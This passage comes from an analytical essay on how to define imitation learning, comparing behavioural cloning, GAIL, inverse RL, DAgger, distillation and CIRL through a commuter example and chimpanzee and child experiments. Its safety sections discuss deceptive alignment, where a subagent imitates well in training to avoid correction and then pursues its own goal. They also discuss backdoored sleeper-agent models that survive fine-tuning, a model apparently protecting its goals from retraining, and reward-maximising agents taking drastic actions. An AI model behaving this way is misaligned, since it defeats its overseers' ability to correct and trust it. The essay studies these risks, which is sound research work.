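This gap underlies Dai's objection in the LessWrong thread that an imitator of a goal-directed person would have to reason as that person does in novel situations. Shah agreed that the imitator would be as goal-directed as the person, but people are only partly goal-directed, and he thought this alone justified his example.

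Rohin Shah also considered an AI assistant that pursues goal X because he does, and switches to Y when he does. His intuition was that the assistant's goal is really "whatever goal Rohin has". He expected such a system to lack some of the subgoals that most goal-directed agents share, such as staying switched on.

A commenter asked what would make the assistant switch. If the commuter starts taking B every day, a frozen clone, whose parameters stopped changing when training ended, still takes A on 80% of mornings. A clone that keeps training on her record follows her with a delay. After ten more mornings, the record contains 8 trips by A and 12 by B, so the clone takes B 60% of the time. Shah said he had been imagining a system that keeps learning, and he agreed that a frozen network would probably keep pursuing X.

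The commenter noted one exception, a frozen network that has also learned how the person changes her mind. If the commuter's record shows that she takes B during every school term, a clone that knows the date can switch to B in September. But it would also switch to B in the year after her son leaves the school.

Shah's second reply works only if the learner continues to train after deployment, which none of the definitions of imitation learning requires. An ordinary behavioural clone keeps whatever goals it learned in training.

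Shah also denied that a learner of the second kind would be just as goal-directed as the human, because it would be uncertain about what she wants. He cited the off-switch game, a simple model in which such uncertainty removes an agent's incentive to stop people switching it off. If the learner found a new kind of resource, it would acquire the resource only if it was confident that she would, and otherwise it would watch her or ask. Shah admitted that this assumes an imitator that can tell when it is uncertain and act accordingly. The cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda is designed to do this, but the commuter's clone isn't.

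Dai's premise is also open to question. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, combines a search through possible moves with a network that learns to predict what the search will choose. Shah considered the program goal-directed while it was searching. He said the network alone would still beat the person he was talking to, but he wouldn't call it goal-directed. The network imitates a goal-directed process, and it copes with positions it has never seen without searching. Like the noughts-and-crosses player with the table, it would presumably do badly if someone reversed the rules. Dai's argument is therefore most convincing for situations very unlike the training data, which are also the ones that worry people.

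### An argument from good imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue from how an imitator behaves instead of what it wants. "No human has ever gained total control over humanity," they write, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and easy to recognise as one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it probably won't do this.

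The argument, published in *AI Magazine*, applies to supervised learning algorithms that train on human behaviour. Cohen and Hutter contrast these with RL agents, which might understand what people want but don't choose actions on that basis. Training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, so Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show in detail how the training fails. They answer six attempts to do so, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator that hijacks its behaviour. Two are especially relevant to the definition of imitation learning.

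### Is optimal action simpler to describe than human action?

In a 2019 LessWrong post, the machine learning researcher David Krueger argued that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". An imitator might therefore explain some of the human's actions as optimal, and then do whatever is optimal in similar situations, which could include taking control of humanity to ensure X.

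Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all its data, and that a model in which people act like humans in most contexts but like perfect optimisers in a few special ones is penalised for its complexity. They add that no human has ever behaved optimally in the relevant sense. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who takes over the world to make sure the paper is right.

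In the commuter's case, the first reply depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose that she always takes A in fog. One hypothesis is that she chooses 80/20 in all weathers. Another is that she takes the quickest road in fog and chooses 80/20 otherwise. If the second needs 10 more bits to describe, a learner that prefers simple hypotheses starts by treating it as 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less plausible than the first. Each foggy morning on which she takes A multiplies its relative plausibility by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After five such mornings the combined factor is only about 3, but after 32 it exceeds 1,024. The learner then expects her to take the bridge whenever there is fog.

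So a predictor can come to treat a person as an optimiser in a context where she is consistent enough. This supports Krueger's mechanism but not his conclusion, because choosing the quickest available road is very different from seeking the quickest journey by any means. A commuter who sought the quickest journey by any means would have done something drastic on one of the 32 mornings, such as closing road A to everyone else, and this commuter never did.

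The hypothesis that she behaves normally until some new event and then optimises is harder to eliminate. A Bayesian imitator never quite rules it out, as the argument against relying on a KL penalty showed. For a pure imitator, the remaining probability can be harmless. If the hypothesis needs 100 extra bits, its weight relative to the ordinary one is below one in 10³⁰, and an imitator that samples its actions will almost never act on it. Reinforcement learning is dangerous here because it searches for such possibilities and makes them more likely.

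A commenter on Krueger's post thought that the data would quickly rule out any hypothesis of dangerously powerful planning, but that human-like planning towards a slightly wrong goal might survive longer. The commenter added that imitation is supposed to produce an optimiser, but a weak, lazy and conservative one, because people are like that.

### A subroutine that waits

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described *deceptive alignment* in 2019. Applied to an imitator, the story has four steps:

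1. Training produces a network that contains a *subagent*, a part with a goal of its own.
2. The subagent realises that it is in training, and that poor predictions would lead to changes in its parameters.
3. It makes the network imitate people well, so that training leaves it as it is.
4. After deployment, it pursues its own goal.

The network's predictions in training are as good as an honest imitator's, so the training data can't separate the two.

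Cohen and Hutter first point out that the 2019 examples involve RL agents, and that a result about one algorithm is weak evidence about another. They then argue against step 2. A subagent inside an imitator exists only because it helps with the next prediction. It has no need to model a world that continues after the calculation ends, and it has never observed its own outputs affecting the outside world. It also has no use for a belief about which part of the world "it" is. The story includes all these beliefs but no reason for the subagent to have them.

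Cohen and Hutter also dispute step 3. If the network contains a deceptive subagent, it must also contain a part that does the imitating. During training, the subagent only has to approve that part's output, and "a rock could do that". Training should therefore replace the subagent with a constant "yes", or put its parameters to better use. They call this "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the design of the network. If the subagent and the imitating part share parameters, training may still gradually remove the subagent, but the argument is more complicated.

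A toy network shows where step 3 might survive. Let h be the probability that the imitating part gives to the recorded action, and z the probability under the subagent's own plan. The subagent computes a number x, which sets the share of control, g = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), that it leaves to the imitating part. The network's output is

π = gh + (1 − g)z

Training adjusts x in proportion to the slope of ln π, which is

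g(1 − g)(h − z) / π

With h = 0.8 and z = 0.2, the slope is 0.30 when g is 0.5, but only 0.00075 when g is 0.999. The pressure to change a subagent is therefore about 400 times weaker when it approves almost completely. As Cohen and Hutter say, the pressure isn't zero, and many training methods also shrink parameters that aren't useful. But a subagent could last a long time if nothing else needed its parameters.

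There is some evidence that hidden behaviour can persist through further training. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes experiments on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to behave helpfully until a trigger appeared and then to insert exploitable code. Supervised fine-tuning, RL and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour. Since supervised fine-tuning is imitation learning, this counts against any general claim that further imitation training removes unused behaviour. But the researchers planted the behaviour, so the experiments don't show that training on human data would produce it.

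*The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a case in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that a trained model, which nobody had told to deceive, behaved as if to protect its existing goals from further training. They had supplied the conflicting training objective and the cues about it, and they allowed that the model's written reasoning might come from prediction and not from any motive. Because the model learned about its training from those cues, the case doesn't show that an imitator would reach the beliefs in step 2 unaided. It does suggest that a model can acquire those beliefs by reading, without observing its effects on the world. Cohen and Hutter's reply is therefore weaker for an imitator whose training text describes how developers train imitators.

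### What would a person do with total power?

Vasco Grilo (2024) linked to a preprint of Cohen and Hutter's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter agreed with its conclusion but not its core argument. The commenter said that no human has ever controlled all of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we can't infer from this whether people would take control if they could. The commenter also said there are "zero data" on how anyone behaves with that much power.

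A defender of the argument replied that few people would want, say, $10 trillion without the broad consent of others. The commenter disagreed, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted it, provided they could get it and spend it. The defender also argued that people gain power gradually, that many imitators would keep one another in check, and that hardly anyone would want extinction, because part of the appeal of power is having people around to admire you.

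I find the objection convincing against the first half of the core argument but not the second.

We can't learn from the historical record whether people would refrain from taking control. But the second half needs only the claim that very few people would let everyone die, and there is ordinary evidence for that. So the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that a good imitator probably wouldn't cause extinction. It might still be a tyrant if the person it imitates would be one. A commenter in the LessWrong thread asked whether a machine that mimicked Hitler would be a reason to worry, and Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't remove that worry.

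The commenter on Grilo's post thought imitators are probably safe mainly because they won't have godlike abilities. This is a different kind of safety, and the commenter thought it was unsound to rely on it in the long run.

### Does the argument cover the wider definitions?

Cohen and Hutter's core argument needs a learner whose training makes it resemble a human. Their reply about deception also needs a learner that never observes what its outputs do to the world. The methods that people call imitation learning don't all meet both conditions:

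| Learner | Does training aim at resemblance? | Does it learn from the effects of its actions? | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | Yes | No | Yes |
| GAIL | Yes | Yes, through practice | The core argument does, but part of the reply about deception doesn't |
| IRL followed by ordinary RL | No, it aims at a high inferred reward | Yes, through practice or a model of the world | No |
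| Approval-directed agent | No, it aims at high predicted approval | Not necessarily | No |
| Language model after RL | Only partly, if a penalty keeps it near an imitator | Usually, through the reward | No |

GAIL is an awkward case for the core argument. It trains the learner to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator, as the argument requires, but the learner's practice during training would give a subagent evidence that the subagent's actions have effects.

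With IRL, the answer depends on the second step. Soft RL on a well-fitted reward can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in a familiar environment, so the core argument has some force there. Nothing in ordinary RL on the same reward keeps the agent's behaviour human-like. If closing road A to other drivers would cut the commuter's journey to 12 minutes, an agent that maximises her inferred reward would favour closing it, whereas her clone has no example of her doing anything like that to imitate. Cohen and Hutter warn about agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and this agent can be one of them.

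The reassurance about imitation and the warning about maximising long-term reward don't apply to approval-directed agents, which aim to do neither. Their safety depends on whether the human would disapprove of a dangerous action and whether the agent would predict this correctly. Choosing the action with the highest predicted approval tends to favour actions whose approval the agent has overestimated.

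Cohen has treated reward-tuned models as a separate case. Cohen and colleagues, who argued against relying on a KL penalty, classed all the leading language models of the time as RL agents. Anyone who cites Cohen and Hutter to show that today's chatbots are safe is therefore applying their argument to systems that Cohen excludes.

The choice of definition could affect regulation. Cohen and Hutter suggest that regulators could treat imitation learners more leniently than long-term planning agents. If a regulator followed that suggestion using the demonstration-based definition, the lenient rules would also cover IRL followed by ordinary RL, which can produce the planning agents that Cohen and Hutter want to restrict.

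Even the prediction definition may be too loose for some safety arguments. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor whose training takes no account of its effects on the real world. This rules out both RL on those effects and choosing between saved versions of the model by how well they predict after deployment. Suppose designers deploy five clones of the commuter and keep the one with the smallest errors. Each clone was trained only on prediction, so all five are imitators on the usual definition, but the designers have selected one partly for its effects. The paper's safety case also relies on the claim that accidentally deceptive predictors are exponentially rare, and on a separate guardrail in deployment.

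### Can an imitator keep learning?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the safety of pure imitators will help much even if Cohen and Hutter are right. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, he argued that people learn for months and years as they work on a problem, and that a model trained only to imitate them can't. If so, developers who want a system that makes discoveries will have to add another kind of learning, and the result will no longer be a pure imitator.

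Byrnes's test case was AlphaZero, which learns chess by playing against itself. In his example, AlphaZero trains until it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. Researchers then train an ordinary network on records of how AlphaZero improved from 0 to 2500. Byrnes was confident that this network, with its parameters frozen, couldn't continue the improvement to 3500, and he thinks human learning over months is the same kind of process as AlphaZero's improvement. He accepted that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could continue it.

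His opponent had based a safety proposal on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion. He at first called the chess claim "certainly false". After learning that it included future imitation methods, he said it would work if the network could use the same chess simulator. He planned to improve imitation until a model could copy people faithfully for longer, including how they learn.

Another commenter described how a language model might do something similar in Go. It could write out board positions with an estimate of each move's value, look a few moves ahead, correct the estimates and train on the corrected versions. A model with a 200,000-token context window can fit about 200 boards. Byrnes said he didn't particularly disagree, because his point was that something has to update the parameters. In this scheme the updates come from the model's own improved estimates, not from a record of what a human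 did, so the new skill doesn't come from imitation.

Byrnes gave an example of why this matters for safety. An agent starts out as a clone of people who play Pac-Man and are kind to the ghosts. Its designers then use RL to improve its score, and it soon stops being kind. The first stage of training was imitation, but Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer covers the agent.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argued that if a language model kept learning through repeated training, the learning would come from the code that collects data and updates the parameters, not from imitation.

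One reply is that a model may not need to update its parameters. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes, memory files and summaries of earlier work will make a practical form of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. The technique has flaws. In the post's example, Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up an irrelevant note, although Claude ignores it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the field now treats continual learning as a problem of managing what is in the model's context.

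Some people at the leading companies have been more optimistic than Byrnes about continual learning in general. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In July 2026, Harrington and colleagues still described continual learning as the next question for the field.

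A solution wouldn't necessarily refute Byrnes, since his claim is about where the learning comes from. If notes are enough, a pure imitator could use them and still be an imitator under the prediction definition, because its parameters would come only from predicting people. But after months of work, it would be predicting what a person would do with a long file of notes that no person wrote, and the human data might contain nothing similar. If notes aren't enough and the developers start training the model on the results of its own work, Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer applies, whatever the developers call the method.

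## Which criteria would settle the borderline cases?

People who disagree about whether a method is imitation are often answering different questions. When Dai grouped approval-directed agents with IRL, he was asking whether a learner can find actions that the human never considered. Cohen and Hutter care about what the training process rewards, while the demonstration-based definition depends on where the data come from. Asking these questions separately makes it easier to see what is unusual about a method. The five questions below are a synthesis of the arguments so far, and no one in the field has adopted them as a standard.

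1. Evidence: does the learner learn from the demonstrator's behaviour, or from something else, such as her ratings or a reward that an engineer wrote?
2. Convergence: with unlimited demonstrations, and in the situations they cover, would the learner end up behaving as she does?
3. Mistakes: if she keeps making the same mistake, does the learner make it too?
4. Carry-over: when the situation changes, does the learner bring her actions with it, or a goal that it attributes to her?
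5. Choice: does the learner sample from a prediction of her action, or pick the action with the highest score?

The commuter's clone counts as an imitator on all five questions, and an RL agent that an engineer has set to minimise travel time counts as one on none. The question about mistakes is about stable mistakes. Suppose the commuter still drives round the block every morning to avoid roadworks that finished in March. Lowering the clone's temperature can stop it missing turnings at random, but it won't remove the detour, and more data only makes the clone more likely to take it.

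### Chimpanzees, children and a puzzle box

Psychologists have tested a similar distinction on animals and people. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) say that an observer imitates when it copies the form of an action and emulates when it tries to reproduce the result by whatever method it likes.

A demonstrator showed 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary, and 16 children aged three and four at Scottish nurseries, how to get a reward out of a box with a metal rod. She first removed a bolt and pushed the rod into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier. She then opened a door at the front and used the rod to pull the reward out. Only the actions at the front were necessary. One box was opaque. The other was identical but transparent, so an observer could see that the rod achieved nothing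 at the top. Each participant made three attempts with one box, watching three demonstrations before the first attempt and one before each of the others, and then repeated the procedure with the other box.

The table gives the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless hole:

| Participants | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
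| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless step once they could see that it was useless, and those that began with the clear box kept ignoring the top of the opaque one. The children kept copying the step, even though the experimenter tried to discourage this by telling them to do whatever they thought necessary and leaving the room. The groups were small, with six chimpanzees or eight children each, but Call, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005), in *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning*, also found that chimpanzees mainly reproduced results while children often reproduced actions. According to *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, many later studies have found that children copy visibly unnecessary actions from about 14 months of age, which psychologists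 call *overimitation*.

With the clear box, the children resemble BC and the chimpanzees resemble an agent that pursues an inferred goal. The opaque box is less informative because a chimpanzee that wants the food and can't see which step releases it has a good reason to copy every step. Both kinds of learner would therefore behave alike until the box became transparent. The bridge similarly revealed the difference between the commuter's clone and the reward inferred from her driving.

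A single animal can also imitate in one respect and not in another. The demonstrator lifted the door for half of the chimpanzees and slid it for the rest. Those that saw it lifted then lifted it themselves a median of 96% of the time, compared with a median of 33% for those that saw it slid. The chimpanzees therefore copied how to open the door, even though many of them left out the useless hole. As with the matching definition, whether the behaviour counts as imitation depends on which features of it the researcher measures.

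Children don't copy everything either. Horner and Whiten suggest that the children copied the useless step partly because they thought the demonstrator meant to do it. In an earlier study by Stephen Want and Paul Harris, the demonstrator said "Oops" after an irrelevant action, and three-year-olds left it out. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light with her forehead. They used their foreheads too if her hands had been free, but used their hands if she had wrapped herself in a cloth that covered hers. The usual interpretation is that the infants considered why she had used her head. If so, they were inferring her reasons to decide what to copy, which is close to using IRL as a technique for imitation.

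Psychologists also disagree about definitions. *The direct perception hypothesis* reports a controversy over whether emulation requires understanding goals, since an observer could reproduce a result just by having seen it. *Social learning in humans and other animals* defines imitation as adopting both another individual's goal and the sequence of actions that leads to it. Under that definition, behavioral cloning, the only method that every machine learning definition includes, isn't imitation unless the trained network happens to acquire the demonstrator's goal.

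### Modelling the two strategies separately

Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, expressed the distinction between imitation and emulation as competing mathematical models of the same person's behavior. The published version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), calls the strategies choice imitation and goal emulation.

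Two groups of 30 people did the task in a brain scanner. Each of three slot machines paid out green, blue or red tokens in known proportions. Only one colour was worth money at any time, and the valuable colour changed without warning. On two thirds of the trials, participants watched somebody who knew the valuable colour choose a machine. On the rest, they chose for themselves. They never saw how much money the other player won, so they couldn't learn from the winnings which machine paid well. One machine was out of order on each trial, which made it possible to tell the two strategies apart. An imitator repeats the other player's choice, while an emulator works out which colour the player was after and finds the best available machine for it.

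A later version of the task shows this more clearly. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, replaced the machines with fishing boats and the tokens with fish. Suppose that boat 1 has an 80% chance of catching the valuable fish, boat 2 has a 20% chance and boat 3 has none. The participant sees an expert make three choices and then has to choose:

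| Trial | Boats available | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | The expert takes boat 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | The expert takes boat 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | The expert takes boat 2 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | An imitator takes boat 2; an emulator takes boat 1 |

The expert took boat 2 more often and more recently, but only because boat 1 wasn't there. The emulator's calculation gives each boat the value

Q(boat) = Σ P(fish i is the valuable one) × P(the boat catches fish i)

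where the expert's choices determine the first probability. The simplest imitator gives a value of 1 to the last boat the expert took and 0 to the others. A mixed model combines the two sets of choice probabilities, with a weight ω on emulation:

P(boat) = ω P_emulate(boat) + (1 − ω) P_imitate(boat)

A model that shifted between emulation and imitation predicted people's choices better than either strategy alone. In the first group that Charpentier and colleagues tested, it correctly predicted 76.5% of the choices of people it hadn't been fitted to, compared with 71.3% for the best imitation model and 68.3% for the best emulation model. In the second group, the figures were 74.9%, 71.6% and 67.9%. The average weight on emulation in the first group was 60% when the valuable colour changed often and the machines were fairly predictable, and 47% when the colour seldom changed and the machines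 were less predictable. The second group showed a similar shift.

The imitation half of the model is less well supported. In the original version, people gradually learn which machine the other player favours, but this predicted brain signals only in the first group, not in the second. Charpentier and colleagues then tried an imitator that copies only the most recent available choice. They chose this model after seeing the data, although it did at least as well as the old one in both groups. Levy and colleagues gave it some independent support, as a mixture of emulation and this one-step imitation again fitted best among their 226 participants, with a weight of about 64% on emulation. On the fourth trial of the fishing sequence, people made the emulator's choice 62% of the time. Multiplying the reward by ten made no detectable difference.

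In these models, the two strategies differ in what they carry over. Levy and colleagues convert the values into probabilities in the same way for both, so the emulator doesn't always choose the highest-scoring boat, though it would still count as an emulator if it did. In simulations where the valuable fish hardly ever changed, gradual imitation and emulation ended up making the same correct choices, a small example of how BC and IRL agree in a fixed environment. Emulation had a clear advantage over gradual imitation when the valuable fish changed every five to ten days.

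*Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* supports the narrower use of "imitation", because it treats IRL and a simple imitative strategy as rival explanations of how people learn by watching. But its experiments suggest that one person can use both strategies within a few minutes, so a single label may not fit everything that person does.

### The tests applied

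The table lists the answers for each method. "IRL for matching" means inferring a reward and running soft RL on it to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. "IRL for transfer" means running ordinary RL on the inferred reward, possibly in a new environment. A reward-tuned model is a language model trained with RL, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

| Learner | Evidence is her behaviour? | Converges on it? | Copies stable mistakes? | Carries over | Chooses by |
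|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | Yes | Yes, if it can represent her policy | Yes | Actions | Sampling |
| GAIL | Yes, plus practice | Yes, under the same condition | Yes | Actions | Sampling, after training to maximise a score |
| IRL for matching | Yes | Yes, if the reward is flexible enough | Yes, under the same condition | A goal, which may fit only the old situation | Sampling, with higher scores more likely |
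| IRL for transfer | Yes | Not in general | Only those it takes for preferences | A goal | Maximum |
| Approval-directed agent | Only if it learns about approval from demonstrations | Only if she approves of nothing but what she would do | Mistakes in her judgement | Her standards for judging actions | Maximum |
| Reward-tuned model | Partly | Only as the penalty becomes very large | Those that the reward doesn't discourage | Some of each | Sampling from a prediction that the reward has altered |

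### Unusual kinds of demonstration

DAgger seems to belong with BC, since it trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions. But the demonstrator labels states while the learner drives, so the evidence is what she says she would do, which can differ from what she does. Suppose the commuter took B twice because she missed the turning. She wouldn't label the junction with a mistake she didn't mean to make, so she would label it with A every time. With unlimited labels, DAgger would then converge on taking A every morning, while BC would converge on 80/20.

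What the designer asks the demonstrator therefore matters. "Which road would you take here?" calls for a prediction of her own behaviour, "Which road should the car take?" calls for advice, and "How good would each road be?" calls for the ratings that an approval-directed agent needs. A person might easily answer the second question when asked the first. DAgger still passes the convergence test if her answers match what she does. Its theory assumes this match, because in the theory the labels come from the demonstrator's own policy.

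Implicit imitation, in which the learner sees only states, is also called learning from observation. It accounts for 11 of the 31 papers that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review in detail. One way to do it is to learn an *inverse dynamics model*, which estimates the action that led from one state to the next. If T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, then

P(a | s, s′) ∝ T(s′ | s, a) π_E(a | s)

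A learner can fill in the missing actions this way and then clone them. It doesn't know the demonstrator's policy π_E, so it has to use a substitute, such as the action frequencies in its own practice. The choice of substitute matters only when several actions could have led to s′, because the observations then can't show which one the demonstrator took. For example, two drivers may slow down equally fast, one by braking and the other by changing gear, and a record of their positions would look the same.

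Newer methods mostly skip this step and search directly for a policy that produces similar states. They can match the demonstrator's journey without matching her actions, so they pass the convergence test only if the designer measures states. By Horner and Whiten's definition this looks more like emulation than imitation, because the learner reproduces results by its own methods. Yet the learner need not infer any goal, as when a car follows the commuter's route exactly, including the pointless detour around the finished roadworks. Psychologists have used "emulation" both for copying results and for pursuing a goal, although the two are different.

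In *knowledge distillation*, one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis exclude it from imitation learning, apart from one paper they include for its topic. Their reason is that an imitator is trained only on the action the expert chose, whereas a distilled network is trained on the probability the teacher gave every action. At a crossroads, for example, an imitator learns that the expert turned right, while a distilled network might learn that the teacher gave turning right a probability of 80%.

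The distinction is clear, but it concerns the data and not what the learner aims at. If a network gives A and B the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the usual loss for a student that gives A the probability p is

−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The BC loss on the commuter's ten mornings is −8 ln p − 2 ln(1 − p), which is ten times the distillation loss and is also minimized at p = 0.8. In general, the average loss over actions sampled from a policy equals the loss against that policy's full distribution, so with unlimited data the two students would learn the same policy. With only ten mornings, the sample might have included seven or nine trips by A, but the distilled student avoids this sampling error because it learns from the teacher's probabilities directly.

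Excluding distillation therefore means that a model counts as an imitator if it is trained on another model's sampled replies but not if it is trained on the probabilities behind them, which is odd. The exclusion also fits poorly with the survey's definition, under which the learner approximates the expert's policy and can use "other supervisory signals". A separate name for distillation is still useful in practice, because human demonstrators can't supply the exact probabilities of their actions.

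In *self-imitation*, the learner is its own demonstrator. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues introduced a version in 2018 in which an RL agent keeps a record of its past actions and trains to repeat those that turned out better than expected. For each recorded action, it minimises

−ln π(a | s) × max( R − V(s), 0 )

R is the total reward that followed, and V(s) is the total the agent expected from that state. Without the second factor, this would be BC. Suppose an agent tries routes A and B on five mornings each and scores −1 per minute. It expects a total of −25, so each trip by A gets a weight of 5 and each trip by B gets zero. It learns to take A, as ordinary RL would. The data are records of behaviour and the training step is prediction, but the reward determines which records count. The agent also has no independent demonstrator to converge on, since its own behaviour changes as it learns. This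 case stretches the word "imitation" further than any other here, and a definition that requires the demonstrator to be somebody else would exclude it.

### A demonstrator who teaches

IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which drops this assumption. A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human may do better by teaching the robot than by performing the task as well as she can.

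Suppose the commuter's new car observes her for one morning and then drives her to a temporary office for 100 mornings. The quick road there takes 16 minutes, and a road past a bakery takes 23. The car's model of her preferences correctly includes a dislike of long drives. It gives equal probability to every value from 0 to 20 minutes for how much extra driving she would accept to pass a bakery. The true value is 8 minutes.

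On the morning of the demonstration she can take A, which lasts 20 minutes, or B, which lasts 30 but passes her usual bakery, making it as good to her as a 22-minute drive. If she considers only that day's drive, she takes A. The car infers that a bakery is worth less than 10 minutes to her, or 5 on average. That doesn't justify a road that is 7 minutes slower, so the car takes the quick road on all 100 mornings, though each time it is one minute worse for her than the slower road. If she takes B to teach the car, she loses 2 minutes that day, but the car estimates that a bakery is worth 15 minutes and takes the road she prefers, which saves her the equivalent of 100 minutes. A car that expects her to teach in this way would estimate about 13.5 minutes and make the same choice.

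A behavioural clone of that lesson would drive B every morning, although she took B only to teach the robot. CIRL passes the evidence test because the robot learns from what she does, but the robot isn't meant to converge on her behaviour, because the lesson and its later actions have different purposes.

The robot's goal also differs from the person's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a person who wants coffee in the morning doesn't want a robot that wants coffee. A robot that copied her morning routine would try to make a cup and drink it, and one that adopted her desire would want the coffee for itself. In CIRL, the robot is rewarded when she has coffee, so it makes a cup and gives it to her.

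Shah put CIRL in the same unclear middle group as imitation learning because both take their goals from somebody else. That similarity is real, but it concerns the goal's source. A commenter replied that learning about a person to help her isn't fundamentally different from learning about a racing car to make it go faster, though only the second seems to give an agent dangerous subgoals. The commenter also asked how designers could ensure that a system's goal is really for the human to get what she wants, and not a substitute that diverges from this in new situations. That concern puts CIRL with IRL for transfer on the carry-over test.

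### Where the tests conflict

IRL used to match behaviour passes the convergence test but carries over a goal. Defining imitation by convergence therefore groups this method with behavioural cloning, even though the two can behave very differently in new situations. The carry-over test separates them, but on its own it can't distinguish a learner that uses an inferred goal to predict the commuter's choices from an agent that maximises the inferred reward.

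The convergence and choice tests both count against a clone that always outputs its most probable action, even though it matches the commuter's actions more often than a clone that samples. One reason to call it an imitator anyway is that it picks the action it predicts she is most likely to take, whereas an approval-directed agent picks the action it predicts she would rate most highly. On that view, what the score measures matters more than whether the learner picks the action with the highest score.

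The mistakes test needs information that demonstrations can't provide. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal which habits are mistakes. The commuter, for example, might drive round the block because she likes the view. Horner and Whiten avoided the problem by inventing the useless step themselves. A designer could do the same by asking a demonstrator to include a pointless detour, then giving the learner a map that shows the shorter route. Ordinary BC would keep the detour, but an agent that maximised a reward based on travel time would drop it. A large model trained on many people might drop it too, if people in its data usually skip steps they can see are useless. That model would still be imitating people in general, even though it didn't copy this demonstrator.

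Each definition of imitation learning leaves out something that one of the tests identifies. The demonstration-based definition uses the evidence test, which is the easiest to apply because anyone can check what data the designers used. But it groups the commuter's clone with a CIRL robot that would never drive as she did, and it may exclude a distilled network that learns exactly the same policy as a clone. The matching definition includes the distilled network but excludes most of the methods that their inventors call better-than-demonstrator imitation learning. Whether it includes a learner that sees only states depends on what the designer measures.

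The prediction definition combines evidence with choice and gives the most definite answers about how a system was trained. But it departs from ordinary usage in machine learning by excluding GAIL, which has "imitation learning" in its name, and many of the observation-only methods that make up about a third of the survey's papers.

A definition based on carry-over would be closest to the psychologists' distinction, and it concerns the behaviour people most want to predict. But designers would have to test a learner in changed situations before they could classify it, and the classification might vary between situations. For example, the chimpanzees that began with the opaque box would have counted as imitators in their first session and as emulators half an hour later.
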